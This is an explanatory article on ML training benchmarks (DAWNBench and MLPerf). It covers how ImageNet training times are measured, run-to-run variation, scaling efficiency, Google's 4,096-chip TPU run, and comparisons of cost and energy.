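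| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx | 128 V100 GPUs | 18 min 6 s |
| December 2018 | Huawei Cloud | 128 V100 GPUs | 9 min 22 s |
| May 2019 | Huawei Cloud | 128 V100 GPUs | 2 min 43 s |
| March 2020 | Alibaba Cloud | 16 cloud machines | 2 min 38 s |

Coleman and colleagues summarise this as a fall from less than 30 minutes to under 3. The first figure is slightly low, since Google's official time was 30 minutes and 43 seconds. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) gives 30 minutes with checkpointing (saving copies of the weights during training) and 24 minutes without it, so Coleman and colleagues may have meant the second number. The three entries between September 2018 and May 2019 used the same number of the same GPU, but the time still fell by a factor of more than six, so the improvement must have come from software, training methods or the network between the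 machines.

DAWNBench let entrants change almost anything, so it was a good place to try out ideas. The fast.ai team, a small research and teaching group, began training on shrunken images, which a GPU processes faster, and raised the resolution as training went on. Google entered AmoebaNet-D, a network designed by automated search. On one cloud TPU, AmoebaNet-D reached the target in about seven and a half hours, compared with almost nine for ResNet-50, but Petrik notes that, unlike ResNet-50, it could not scale to half a TPU Pod.

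The same freedom made the results hard to interpret, because a buyer comparing fast.ai's time with Google's could not tell how much of the difference came from the chips and how much from the training method. Mattson and colleagues call this a weakness of DAWNBench and address it with MLPerf's closed division. Stanford DAWN helped create MLPerf and, according to its *DAWNBench* page, stopped accepting DAWNBench entries on 27 March 2020 so that the field could concentrate on one benchmark.

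### Whether networks trained for speed work on new photographs

A fixed accuracy target could lead competitors to choose settings that work better on the validation images than on others. Every run is tested on the same 50,000 photographs, and competitors try thousands of settings against them. A network that reached the target this way would be less useful than its accuracy suggests.

Coleman and colleagues tested this by collecting new photographs. They searched Flickr with keywords for each ImageNet class and kept only images posted after 1 January 2014, so that none could already be in ImageNet. A person marked the top five results for each class as correct or incorrect, which gave 2,864 images from 886 of the 1,000 classes. Neither contest had published its trained networks, so the researchers reran the entrants' code and compared the resulting networks with pretrained ones that come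 with PyTorch.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy on the new images | Top-1 accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made ResNet-18 | 89.5% | 71.7% |
| Ready-made ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 77.4% |
| Ready-made ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| DAWNBench ResNet-50, one TPU | 92.6% | |
| DAWNBench ResNet-50, fast.ai, 8 to 128 GPUs | 91.3–91.9% | |
| DAWNBench AmoebaNet-D, one TPU | 91.3% | |
| MLPerf v0.5 ResNet-50, one DGX-1 | | 77.6% |

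Coleman and colleagues conclude that networks trained for speed generalize nearly as well as others, and their results support this with some reservations. Five of the six DAWNBench networks scored 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than the ready-made ResNet-50. With fewer than 3,000 images, chance in the choice of photographs can shift a score by about half a point, so these gaps may be partly noise, but nearly all the differences are in the same direction. The MLPerf network classified about six more photographs correctly than the ready-made one, but it was the only MLPerf image classifier in the test and was trained on a single eight-GPU server. The test did not include networks from MLPerf's biggest systems, which use large minibatches and the most aggressive tuning.

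The team ran two other checks. It tested MLPerf's two translation models on sentences from outside their training and validation data. The fast versions scored as well as the reference versions on a measure of overlap with human translations (23.63 against 23.44 for GNMT and 26.78 against 26.60 for the Transformer). The team also checked whether a fast-trained ImageNet network is a good starting point for other tasks, a common use of such networks. It froze the convolutions of one DAWNBench entry and retrained only the last layer on three new data sets. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* reports nearly the same accuracy as an ordinary network on cats versus dogs and on butterflies, but 1.87% worse on 200 kinds of bird, the hardest of the three.

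The same post gives another reason for a high target. The researchers adjusted the learning-rate schedule so that a ResNet reached 91% or 92% top-5 accuracy as fast as possible. This worked, but it could leave the network unable to reach higher accuracies. A contest with a low target would reward such schedules.

### Faster training and the number of ideas researchers try

AI Index gives a reason to follow ImageNet training times other than comparing machines fairly. The faster an organisation can train a system, the sooner it can evaluate it and update it with new data, which makes the organisation more productive. It contrasts training that takes a few seconds with training that takes a few hours, in how many ideas researchers would explore and how risky those ideas might be. It reports that MLPerf's best time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020.

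The reasoning is plausible. A researcher whose runs take a week will probably stick to safe ideas, because trying something odd could waste the whole week. If a run takes a minute, there is little to lose. Shallue and colleagues make a similar point in their introduction, and add that faster training lets people use more data, which helps because for many important problems the best models are still improving when researchers stop training them.

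But neither source tests the claim. AI Index offers a thought experiment, and Shallue and colleagues measured weight updates, not what researchers did with the time they saved. A proper test would compare the experiments a group ran before and after it got a faster system. The closest thing to evidence is Graphcore's preparation for MLPerf. Experiments that would take 51 days at the system's final speed would have taken more than five months at its original speed. Shorter runs clearly leave time for more of them, but Graphcore was searching for better settings for a known network, which is hardly the kind of risky idea AI Index describes.

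The claim also assumes that the researchers with the ideas can use the fastest systems. AI Index itself notes that the amount of hardware behind the best times increased dramatically. In 2019, the same task took about 14 hours on a single V100, roughly a thousand times the 47-second record. An analyst quoted by AIwire thought that companies would pay to avoid such a wait, since "they are not going to wait half a day or more". University groups and small firms often don't have that option.

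An organisation that owns a huge system can sometimes test many ideas sooner by running each on a single chip than by running each as fast as possible on the whole machine. Google's v0.6 entry took about 77 seconds on 1,024 TPU chips. By AIwire's arithmetic, based on a smaller Google system, one such chip would need 11.25 hours. A lab with 1,024 ideas would therefore need about 22 hours to test them one after another on the whole machine, but only a little over 11 to test them all at once on one chip each. The parallel runs finish sooner because the chips lose no time to communication and can use small minibatches. Testing one idea at a time is still better when each idea depends on the result of the last, because the first result arrives after about 77 seconds.

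Renting machines makes fast training more accessible. Fast.ai's 18-minute run used GPUs in Amazon's cloud, and BigDATAwire (2018) reports that it cost about $40 and used as many processors as Google's earlier record. DAWNBench's table puts the cost at $118.07, perhaps because its rules excluded the cheaper spare capacity that cloud companies sell at changing prices. A small team could afford a few runs at either price, but not thousands. By March 2020, Alibaba Cloud had trained ResNet-50 to DAWNBench's target on a single rented machine in 21 minutes and 38 seconds, for $7.43. For most researchers, a time like that matters more than the record because it is how long they would actually wait.

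## How the training time is measured

MLPerf's clock starts when the system first accesses any training or validation data. It stops when the network reaches the quality target, which from v0.6 on was 75.9% top-1 accuracy on the validation images. The measured time is only part of what someone renting a machine waits between submitting a job and having a trained network.

The measured time includes everything the system does between those two moments, including reading the photographs from storage, decoding and cropping them, computing and exchanging gradients, and testing the network on the validation images. A system with fast chips but slow storage therefore gets a slow time, which is appropriate because its owner would have to wait for the storage too.

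### What stays off the clock

MLPerf lets entrants leave out three kinds of preparation, and Mattson and colleagues give a reason for each.

System initialization gets a cluster ready for a job. Operators may run diagnostics on every machine, for example, or the job may wait in a queue. How long this takes depends on the administrators' choices and how busy the cluster is, and has little to do with how well the cluster trains networks.

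Model creation includes compiling, in which some software frameworks translate the description of a network into a program optimized for particular chips. Under the rules that Mattson and colleagues described in 2020, entrants could leave up to 20 minutes of model creation out of the measured training time, but any time beyond that counted.

Data reformatting means packing the images into a form that a system can read quickly. ImageNet comes as more than a million separate picture files, and engineers usually convert them into a few large database files. They do this once and use the result for many training runs, so MLPerf doesn't count it in the training time. But entrants may not move training work into this step. They have to make the random crops of each image while the clock runs, rather than saving them beforehand.

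If a cluster spends 15 minutes on diagnostics, 23 minutes compiling and 30 minutes training, the whole process takes 68 minutes, but MLPerf records 33. It counts the 30 minutes of training and the three minutes of compiling above the 20-minute limit.

In v0.6, MLPerf added a time budget for initializing large systems, according to Kumar and colleagues. Some of the biggest machines' improvement between the first two rounds may therefore come from this allowance.

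### Testing accuracy while the clock runs

A run can end only when a test shows that the network has reached the target accuracy. In v0.6, ResNet-50 entrants tested accuracy every four epochs. Google's official run took 72.8 epochs and 76.9 seconds, so its 1,024 chips stopped training for a test about every 4.2 seconds, or about 18 times in all.

The tests need little computation. Between two tests, the system trains on about 5.1 million images, while a test uses only 50,000 and computes no gradients. Most of the overhead comes from switching between training and testing. If each switch took half a second, 18 of them would take 9 seconds, which is 12% of Google's run. In a 14-hour run on one GPU, the same 9 seconds would be negligible. Kumar and colleagues write that frequent switching causes "significant overhead not seen in production use cases".

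Adding chips shortens the training but not the switching, so switching takes up a growing share of the total time. Google's engineers found that the usual arrangement, testing on a few extra chips, could limit how far the benchmark scaled. They wrote a single program that alternates between training and testing on all the chips, so each chip processes only about 49 test images.

In their translation entry, they also cut the Transformer's maximum sentence length from 256 units to 97, the length of the longest example in the test data, partly to speed up testing. This is harmless in a benchmark, but engineers can't do this if they don't know in advance what text their system will have to translate.

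Infrequent testing can also lengthen the measured time. If a network is at 75.8% when tested, training continues for four more epochs, even if a few hundred more updates would have been enough. In Google's run, four more epochs would have added 4.2 seconds, or about 5.5%.

MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write new MLPerf tasks, shows how to balance the time spent on testing against the time lost when a run narrowly misses the target. It recommends spending about 5% of the total time on testing and uses GPT-3, a language model that was an MLPerf task until 2024, as an example. Training took about 580,000 examples, or 284 updates with 2,048 examples each. One test took about as long as one update, so 14 tests would take up 5% of the time. But with only 14 tests, a run that narrowly missed the target would have to process another 41,000 examples before the next test, which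 adds 7%. The working group chose to test after every 24,576 examples instead. This raised the share of time spent on testing to about 8% and lowered the time added by a near miss to 4%.

When tests are very slow, designers can shrink them or leave them out of the measured time. According to AMD, each test in the Llama 3.1 8B task uses only the first 1,024 validation sequences, about 8.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the system saves copies of the weights during training, and the entrant tests them later, outside the timed period.

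### Why identical runs take different times

Identical runs differ mainly because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Fixing these choices would not remove all the variation, because computers round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When thousands of chips add up their gradients, the order can differ from run to run. Some software also times several versions of an operation when it starts and picks the fastest, which may vary between runs.

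Coleman and colleagues found that most of the variation in training time came from the number of epochs the network needed. In the largest v0.5 entry for the Transformer, runs took 7.2 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while an epoch took 56.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Across the large entries they examined, the time per epoch varied by less than 3%. Every run of ResNet-50 on 80 servers, however, took 82 epochs.

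Runs that would have reached the target at slightly different moments can have identical epoch counts, because they all stop at the same test. In MLCommons' figures for RetinaNet, an object detector, every reference run with 256 images per minibatch took four epochs. With 320 images, the average was 4.15 epochs and the standard deviation 0.37, which is what 17 runs of four epochs and three of five would give. Those three runs would have taken 25% longer than the others, although they may have missed the target after four epochs by very little.

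Accuracy early in training varies more from run to run on larger systems. Coleman and colleagues attribute this to the higher learning rates these systems start with. The variation shrinks as the network approaches the target accuracy.

Nominally identical chips can also differ in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) examined large GPU clusters and found the largest variation in performance, 22% on ResNet-50, on the Longhorn cluster in Texas, although most of the machines there ran at the same maximum clock speed. Because the GPUs average their gradients at every update, one slow GPU holds up the rest. Repeating a run on the same machines averages out the randomness of training but not the difference between chips. A buyer whose GPUs are slower than the entrant's may never match the published time.

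### Five runs, of which three count

To reduce the effect of luck, MLPerf requires several runs, drops the fastest and slowest, and publishes the average of the rest. After studying how the reference implementations behaved, Mattson and colleagues chose five runs for vision tasks, so that 90% of results from the same system would fall within 5% of one another. They chose ten runs for other tasks, where the aim was for 90% to fall within 10%.

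Suppose a system's five runs take 30.2, 29.0, 31.4, 29.6 and 33.8 minutes. MLPerf drops 29.0 and 33.8, and the published time is

(29.6 + 30.2 + 31.4) ÷ 3 = 30.4 minutes

The average of all five runs would be 30.8 minutes. If the slowest run had taken 60 minutes, that average would rise to 36.0, but the published time would still be 30.4. Likewise, one very fast run can't improve the result by much. Two very slow runs would affect it, because MLPerf drops only the slowest.

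The number of runs now depends on the task. For v3.0, Dell Technologies lists at least five for image classification and object detection, ten for the language model BERT, speech recognition and recommendation, 40 for medical image segmentation and three for GPT-3. According to MLCommons, the medical task has a very small data set and varies a lot, while GPT-3 is expensive to train. With three runs, the published time is the middle one, because the fastest and slowest are dropped. Llama 3.1 405B also has three runs, and its epoch count varies by only 3% to 4%.

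### When a gap between two entries means something

The usual measure of how much repeated runs vary is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If it is 5%, about two thirds of runs typically fall within 5% of the average. Coleman and colleagues reran the best DAWNBench entries for ImageNet and computed it for their training times. (They write "variance" where the usual definition has the standard deviation, presumably a slip, since variance divided by the mean is not a percentage.)

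| Entry | Coefficient of variation | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fast.ai, 8 GPUs | 5.3% | 4 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai, 32 GPUs | 11.2% | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai, 64 GPUs | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, fast.ai, 128 GPUs | 12.2% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, one cloud TPU | 4.5% | 5 of 5 |
| AmoebaNet-D, one cloud TPU | 2.3% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, half a TPU Pod | 2.5% | 4 of 4 |

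The fast.ai entries varied most, and three of their 20 runs never reached the target. Coleman and colleagues attribute the failures to fast.ai's use of shrunken images. The other entries varied by at most 4.5%. MLPerf's v0.5 ResNet-50 runs on one eight-GPU server varied by 6.7%, and all of them reached the target.

Tang and colleagues report a much smaller variation for their image-classification task, 1.12% over eight runs of about 62 epochs each, but they measured the number of epochs, not the time. The two teams may also have tested accuracy at different intervals. When tests are infrequent, a run that narrowly misses the target can train for several more epochs before the next test. ImageNet classification is one of the steadier tasks in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, where the variation was 12% for speech recognition and 24% for image captioning.

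Coleman and colleagues conclude that training time can reliably distinguish between systems, though not between close ones. They say that when single runs have a coefficient of variation of 14%, two systems within 14% of each other are hard to tell apart, but a twofold difference in speed is easy to see. Averaging the middle three of five runs cuts the random variation by a little more than half, so 6.7% per run becomes about 3% in a published time.

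This is close to MLCommons's estimate of the remaining uncertainty, which is "very roughly" plus or minus 2.5% for imaging tasks and 5% for others. A published time of 30.4 minutes therefore represents a range of 29.6 to 31.2 minutes. A rival's time of 31.2 minutes has a range of 30.4 to 32.0, which overlaps the first, so either system could be faster. A rival's time of 33 minutes has a range of 32.2 to 33.8, so the difference is probably real. As a rule of thumb, a gap between two ImageNet times is meaningful if it is more than 5% and not if it is less than 2.5%. For language tasks, the gap should be about 10% to be meaningful.

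By this rule, the two fastest closed-division times in v0.6, Google's 1.28 minutes and Nvidia's 1.33, were nearly tied. They differ by 4%, and their ranges overlap slightly. Fujitsu's open-division time of 1.1 minutes is well below both.

### Reference convergence points

MLPerf also compares the number of epochs an entry takes to reach the target with the number the reference implementation needs. This is because all five runs could reach the target too early, and averaging them would not correct the error. The entrant could be lucky, or its program could differ from the reference in a way reviewers missed. The reference figures are called reference convergence points, and Kanter listed them in a 2021 talk as part of MLPerf's standard method for training.

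The people who maintain a task produce the points by training the reference many times. MLCommons asks them to use at least three minibatch sizes, to do at least twice as many runs at each size as an entrant has to submit (at least ten for a five-run task), and to test accuracy more often than entrants do. They need several minibatch sizes because larger minibatches require more epochs. In v5.1, for example, the reference for Llama 3.1 405B needed about 313,000 training examples with minibatches of 1,152 and about 488,000, or 56% more, with minibatches of 4,608.

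If an entry reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference does with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons scales its time up to the expected number of epochs. Suppose the reference needs 40 epochs on average at a certain minibatch size, and an entrant's runs average 38 epochs and 19.0 minutes. The entrant's system takes half a minute per epoch, so the corrected time is

19.0 × 40 ÷ 38 = 20.0 minutes

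The correction removes the 5% gain from faster convergence and keeps any gain from processing images faster. It does not adjust for slower convergence, so an entrant whose runs took 42 epochs and 21 minutes would still have a time of 21 minutes.

Dell describes the v3.0 rule more strictly, writing that the reference sets a lower bound on epochs that a valid entry "must not surpass". The two descriptions are compatible if MLCommons corrects small differences and rejects large ones. MLPerf's published checking software includes a program, rcp_checker, that makes the comparison for each submission.

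Companies can still benefit from tuning under this rule. The comparison uses the same hyperparameters, so an entrant that finds a learning-rate schedule with fewer epochs can keep the gain, but only if the reference also needs fewer epochs with that schedule. The months Graphcore spent searching before its v1.1 entry could therefore still help.

### Twenty minutes of compiling for a run of half a minute

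The 20-minute limit on compiling looks generous compared with the fastest training times. It is almost 16 times as long as Google's 76.9-second run and 40 times as long as a half-minute run. A system that compiles in one minute gets no advantage over one that takes 19, although someone training ResNet-50 once would notice that difference far more than a few seconds of training time.

Mattson and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that MLPerf has to use public data sets, which are usually much smaller than the ones companies train on. A large system can finish training on them in minutes, so compiling takes up a much larger share of the time than it would in a long industrial run. Leaving it out makes the benchmark more representative of those runs. The limit on how much time can be excluded keeps the benchmark relevant to smaller jobs and discourages ways of compiling that would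 be too resource-intensive in practice.

The argument for excluding compile time is good for long runs. Suppose an engineer spends 19 minutes compiling to make a 30-second run two seconds faster. This would be absurd for a single run of ResNet-50, but if the same compiling sped up a week-long run by the same proportion, it would save about 11 hours. Counting the 19 minutes would hide a technique worth using.

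The argument is weaker for a researcher who wants to try many ideas, which is one reason people give for wanting short training times. Fifty runs of 77 seconds take a little over an hour, but almost 18 hours if each needs 20 minutes of compiling first. An engineer who changes only the learning rate can often reuse the compiled program, but a new network usually needs a new one. For this kind of work, the compile time matters more than the record, and publishing it next to the training time would let readers decide whether to count it.

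## How submissions differ in hardware and scale

Every closed-division entry in a round trains the same network to the same accuracy, but on very different machines. In v0.7, the round of July 2020, the smallest system had 8 accelerators and the largest had 4,096. MLCommons counted 138 results from nine organisations. ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, counted 76 system configurations in its review *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply*. Of these, 55 used Nvidia GPUs, 8 came from Google, 7 from Intel and 6 from Huawei.

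At the small end of the ImageNet task, one entry used eight V100 GPUs in Google's cloud, and Nvidia entered a single server with eight of its newer A100s. Huawei used 512 of its own Ascend 910 chips. Nvidia's fastest entry used a cluster of 2,240 A100s, and Google's used 4,096 TPU v3 chips.

Some entries used no accelerators. Intel entered servers that trained on ordinary processors (CPUs). One such system, with 32 CPUs in eight servers, almost certainly took 409 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to learn to play Go. Silverton Consulting's *ai ml dl hardware performance results from mlperf* (2020) gives the time as 409 seconds, but it also gives 17 seconds for Nvidia's fastest Go entry, which Nvidia lists at 17.07 minutes. These results give no reason to choose CPUs for speed, but ServeTheHome points out that many companies already own them and that they can hold much more data in memory than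 a GPU can.

### Available, preview and research systems

A time of half a minute means one thing if anyone can rent the machine and another if only its maker has one. MLPerf therefore puts every entry in one of three categories, which Mattson and colleagues define as follows:

- Available: customers can buy the hardware or rent it in the cloud, with delivery times that suit the size of the system. The software must have a version number and support for general use, which discourages companies from writing code that works only for the benchmark.
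- Preview: some parts are not yet on sale. In the first rounds, they had to become available within 60 days of submission or by the next round, whichever was later, and the company had to enter the system again as available by then.
- Research: the system contains parts that nobody intends for production, such as a university prototype. The category also takes systems made of ordinary production parts but larger than any configuration on sale.

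The third category is now called "research, development, or internal", and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines it to include hardware that a company uses only for itself. If a company does not resubmit a preview system as available in the next round, MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid.

Google's 4,096-chip machine was a research system that nobody outside the company could rent. Google's engineers built it by joining four pods, the groups of up to 1,024 TPU v3 chips that customers could already rent.

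Google and Nvidia could both announce that they had won v0.7 because they counted different categories of submission. Kumar (2020), in *Google breaks AI performance records in MLPerf with world's fastest training supercomputer*, claimed records in six of the eight tasks, counting entries of every category and size. Nvidia claimed records in all eight among commercially available systems. On ImageNet, Google's research system, which customers could not get at the time, took 0.48 minutes, and Nvidia's available system took 0.76.

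### Why one company files several entries

Each row of MLPerf's results table lists one submitter's training times on one hardware platform with one set of software. A company that changes the chip, the number of chips or the software framework therefore needs another row.

In v0.7, Google entered TPU v3 and the unreleased TPU v4, submitted large research systems alongside cloud systems that customers could use, and ran several tasks in both TensorFlow and JAX. According to Google (2026), it published 10 results in v6.1 on its own Ironwood TPUs and on Nvidia GPUs, because its cloud business rents out both.

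No single system size is best for every task. In v0.7, Google trained its recommendation model on only 256 chips, because the time spent on communication soon outweighed the gain from adding more. In v6.0, the fastest systems that NVIDIA lists ranged from 64 GPUs for recommendation to 8,192 for the largest language models. A company that wants the best time on each task therefore has to submit systems of several sizes. To attract small customers, it has to show what a single server can do.

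### The terms that make up a training time

Hardware enters the training time through three quantities: how many accelerators there are, how fast each one is alone, and how much of that speed survives when they work together. Together they make up the system's throughput, so the formula for training time becomes

time = (epochs × images per epoch) ÷ (accelerators × images per second per accelerator × scaling efficiency) + evaluation time

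Scaling efficiency is the actual speed-up from adding accelerators divided by the speed-up if each one contributed fully. At 60% efficiency, 1,000 accelerators process as many images per second as 600 would at 100% efficiency.

Google's ImageNet entries in v0.6 and v0.7 both used TPU v3 chips but differed in scale. The number of chips rose from 1,024 to 4,096 and the time fell from 76.9 seconds to 28.8, so four times as many chips made training 2.67 times as fast. Part of the shortfall came from the larger minibatch, which raised the number of epochs from 72.8 to 88 and so limited the possible speedup to 3.3 times. The rest came from lower throughput per chip. Dividing the images processed by the number of chips and the total time, including tests, gives about 1,180 images per second per chip in v0.6 and 955 in v0.7, a fall of 19%.

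Efficiency can be measured by throughput or by finishing time. Google's larger system kept 81% of the smaller one's speed per chip when measured in images per second, and 67% when measured by finishing time, which also reflects the extra epochs. The 80-server Nvidia entry in v0.5 had an efficiency of 35% by throughput and 27% by time. The time-based figure is more useful because users wait for the finished network.

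When entries use different chips in different numbers, their training times don't separate chip speed from scaling efficiency. ServeTheHome compared Huawei's 512 Ascend chips with eight V100s in Google's cloud. Huawei had 64 times as many chips and trained about 56 times as fast. One Ascend would be slightly slower than one V100 if both systems scaled equally well, but nearly 1.5 times as fast if Huawei's system scaled at 60% efficiency and the eight V100s lost nothing. These two results can't show which is true. Entries with equal numbers of chips allow a much better comparison of chip speed, which is a good reason to want companies to submit small systems as well as record-breaking ones.

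### What Nvidia gained from a whole cluster

In MLPerf v0.7, Nvidia reported ResNet-50 training times for its A100 GPUs of 0.76 minutes at full scale and 5.30 hours per accelerator. Nvidia says it calculates per-accelerator times by multiplying the time of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the server took 5.30 ÷ 8 = 0.66 hours, or just under 40 minutes. A single A100 might finish in somewhat less than 5.30 hours, because it would not have to exchange gradients with seven others.

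The speed-up from one accelerator to full scale is

5.30 × 60 ÷ 0.76 = 418

NVIDIA's post gives the size of the whole cluster, 2,240 GPUs, but not how many of them ran this entry. If all of them did, the scaling efficiency was 418 ÷ 2,240, or about 19%. This is a lower limit, because using fewer GPUs would mean a higher efficiency, such as 41% with 1,024. With all 2,240 GPUs, the fastest run used about 1,700 accelerator-minutes (accelerators multiplied by minutes), compared with 318 for the single server. The customer would get the network 39 minutes sooner but use more than five times as much GPU time.

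The efficiency percentage depends heavily on the size of the starting system. Genkina's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports about 90% efficiency for the language-model pretraining task in v5.0, but the smallest system there already had 512 GPUs. That figure excludes losses between 8 and 512 GPUs, so it isn't comparable with Nvidia's 19%.

### How Google trained ResNet-50 on 4,096 chips

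Efficiency falls because some work does not shrink when more chips share the job. *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Bradbury and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's engineers reduced that work for v0.7. They used a minibatch of 65,536 images, so each chip handled only 16 per update. The run took about 1,720 updates of less than 17 milliseconds each. When updates are this short, delays that would be negligible on eight chips take up much of the time.

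The first delay came in supplying the chips with photographs, which host computers read and prepare. One late host holds up all 4,096 chips, and hosts that happened to get large JPEG files took longer to decompress them. The engineers stored the photographs uncompressed in the hosts' memory, so the hosts only had to crop each image at random, flip some of them and rescale the pixel values. This left the hosts enough time to prepare images in advance, and the chips used these when a large photograph came up.

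Next, each chip computes the gradient on its 16 images. That is too few for reliable batch normalization, so groups of chips pool their statistics.

Then the chips have to add up their gradients of 25 million numbers each. The machine's chips sit in a grid of 32 by 128. Along the short side, each group of 32 chips forms a ring. Summation takes two steps:

1. Each chip in a ring takes charge of a different 1/32 of the gradient, about 780,000 numbers. The chips pass partial sums around the ring, adding their own values, until each has the total for its share across all 32 chips.
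2. Chips along the long side that are in charge of the same share divide it again, into 128 parts, and add those up in the same way.

Each chip now has about 6,100 numbers, each summed over all 4,096 chips. The order matters because the long side includes the optical cables that join the pods, and by the time the sums reach those cables, each chip has only 1/32 as much data to send as in the first step.

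Sharded weight updates use this arrangement. In ordinary data parallelism, every chip receives the full summed gradient and updates all 25 million weights, so 4,096 chips do the same calculation. In Google's version, each chip updates only the 6,100 weights whose gradients it already has. The new weights then travel back along the long side and around the rings until every chip has a complete copy. In their paper on the v0.6 run, Kumar and colleagues measured how much time this can save. On 1,024 chips, the LARS update for ResNet-50 took about 6% of each step, and the update for the Transformer, which has many more weights, took about 45%.

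The last delay is evaluation, which Google spread over all the chips as it had in v0.6, so each chip processes only about 12 validation images. The JAX version also has the chips add up the number of correct answers among themselves, whereas in the TensorFlow version they send their results to one host, which computes the accuracy.

After all this, the exchange of gradients still took 22% of each step. Adding chips kept reducing the time spent on arithmetic but hardly changed the time for the exchange. Doubling the machine to 8,192 chips with the same minibatch would at best halve the other 78% of the step while the exchange took as long as before. The new step would take 61% as long, making it 1.64 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of chips could not make a step more than about 4.5 times as fast. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that doesn't speed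 up limits the speedup of the whole.

The large minibatch also requires more epochs. Kumar and colleagues report that ResNet-50 reached the target after 44 epochs with minibatches of 4,096 images and after 88 with 65,536. The largest run therefore processed twice as many images as a small one, and improving the chips or the network between them could not reduce that number.

### Which of these methods help ordinary users

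Kumar and colleagues write that the techniques in MLPerf entries generally benefit others, because engineers build them into shared libraries and compilers. The claim is most convincing for gradient summation and sharded updates. Neither depends on the data set or the accuracy test, and both help most with models that have many weights, which have since become more common. Nvidia's engineers developed nearly the same method for sharded updates in the same round. Their "distributed optimizer" divides the weight update among the GPUs in one server, which makes the update up to eight times faster on an A100 server, and Nvidia released it for PyTorch users.

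Some of Nvidia's other changes help people with one GPU. In v0.7, its software could merge a convolution, the batch normalization after it and the simple function that follows into one operation in every layer of ResNet, rather than only in some layers as in earlier rounds. This reduces memory accesses at any scale. Another change lets the CPU send the GPU a whole training step as one command. This matters more as steps get shorter, and it suits networks like ResNet-50 whose inputs always have the same size. Nvidia made many of these improvements available in its public software.

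Fewer users benefit from keeping uncompressed images in memory. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels takes about 560 kilobytes uncompressed, so 1.28 million of them would take about 720 gigabytes. Google's machine could spread them across hundreds of hosts, but a user with a few servers might not have enough memory, and companies often have data sets far larger than ImageNet. Mattson and colleagues drew a similar lesson from MLPerf's first recommendation task, which was a poor test of a real system's memory because its data set was small enough to fit entirely in memory.

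Fast evaluation mostly improves benchmark times, since testing takes up little of a longer run. The carefully tuned minibatch of 65,536 images is also mainly useful for setting the record, because it doubles the computation needed to train the network. It would be worthwhile only for someone who had thousands of idle chips and urgently needed one small network.

MLPerf's training time excludes startup, which a user would notice. The TensorFlow version took 498 seconds to start up on 4,096 chips, 17 times as long as it took to train. JAX started in 134 seconds and trained in 0.47 minutes, practically the same training time as TensorFlow. Most of the difference in startup time came from compiling, because TensorFlow has to compile one program for the whole machine, while in JAX each host compiles its own copy. The two systems look equal in MLPerf's results, although JAX would return the trained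 network in less than a third of the time.

### Comparing entries by cost

MLPerf's founders tried from the start to show buyers what a fast training time costs, but they found no single measure that covers every system. A cloud system has a rental price, a company's own machine has an electricity bill, and a prototype may have neither. In the first two rounds, the results table gave the numbers of processors and accelerators, and cloud entries could include an optional figure called cloud scale. MLPerf calculated it from the number of host processors, the amount of host memory, and the number and type of accelerators. Mattson and colleagues compared it with the prices of three major cloud companies and found that it closely tracked them.

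For v0.7, researchers at Stanford calculated costs themselves. Stanford DAWN's *How do MLPerf v0.7 entries compare on cost?* multiplies the number of accelerators by the training time and an hourly price. It assumes $1.25 for a TPU v3, $6 for an A100, and $2.48 or $3.17 for a V100, depending on its memory. Applied to the entries above, these prices give:

| ImageNet entry | Accelerators | Time | Accelerator-minutes | Cost |
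|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, one server, v0.7 | 8 | 39.8 min | 318 | $32 |
| Nvidia A100, cluster, v0.7 | up to 2,240 | 0.76 min | up to 1,700 | up to $170 |
| Google TPU v3, v0.6 | 1,024 | 1.28 min | 1,310 | $27 |
| Google TPU v3, v0.7 | 4,096 | 0.48 min | 1,970 | $41 |

Google's two runs used far more accelerator-minutes than Nvidia's server but cost about the same, because the assumed price of an A100 is nearly five times that of a TPU v3. The ranking depends heavily on these prices, two of which were guesses. None of the cloud companies whose prices Stanford used offered the A100 yet, so the researchers estimated its price from what a hardware seller charged for V100 and A100 servers. They also had to assume a price for the higher-memory version of the TPU v3. They published their spreadsheet so that others could try different prices.

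The calculation counts only accelerators and only the timed part of a run. Leaving out start-up can make the estimated cost of a very short run misleading. Nobody could rent Google's 4,096-chip machine, but at $1.25 per chip per hour, its 498-second start-up with TensorFlow would cost about $710, compared with $41 for the training. With JAX, start-up would cost about $190. The official time is a better guide to cost for the eight-GPU server, where even the 20 minutes of untimed compiling that MLPerf allows would add only $16.

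### Comparing entries by energy

The founders also planned power measurements for systems that companies run themselves, but the first power and energy results for MLPerf Training didn't arrive until June 2024, with v4.0. Kanter (2024) announced them in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement*, singled out a new submitter, Sustainable Metal Cloud, for providing them, and thanked the group responsible for "finishing what we began many years ago".

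The energy for a training run is the average power multiplied by the time, so a larger system can finish sooner but use more energy. If each eight-GPU server in Nvidia's v0.7 entries drew 6 kilowatts, the single-server entry would use about 4 kilowatt-hours to train ResNet-50. The 280-server cluster, running for 0.76 minutes, would use about 21 kilowatt-hours.

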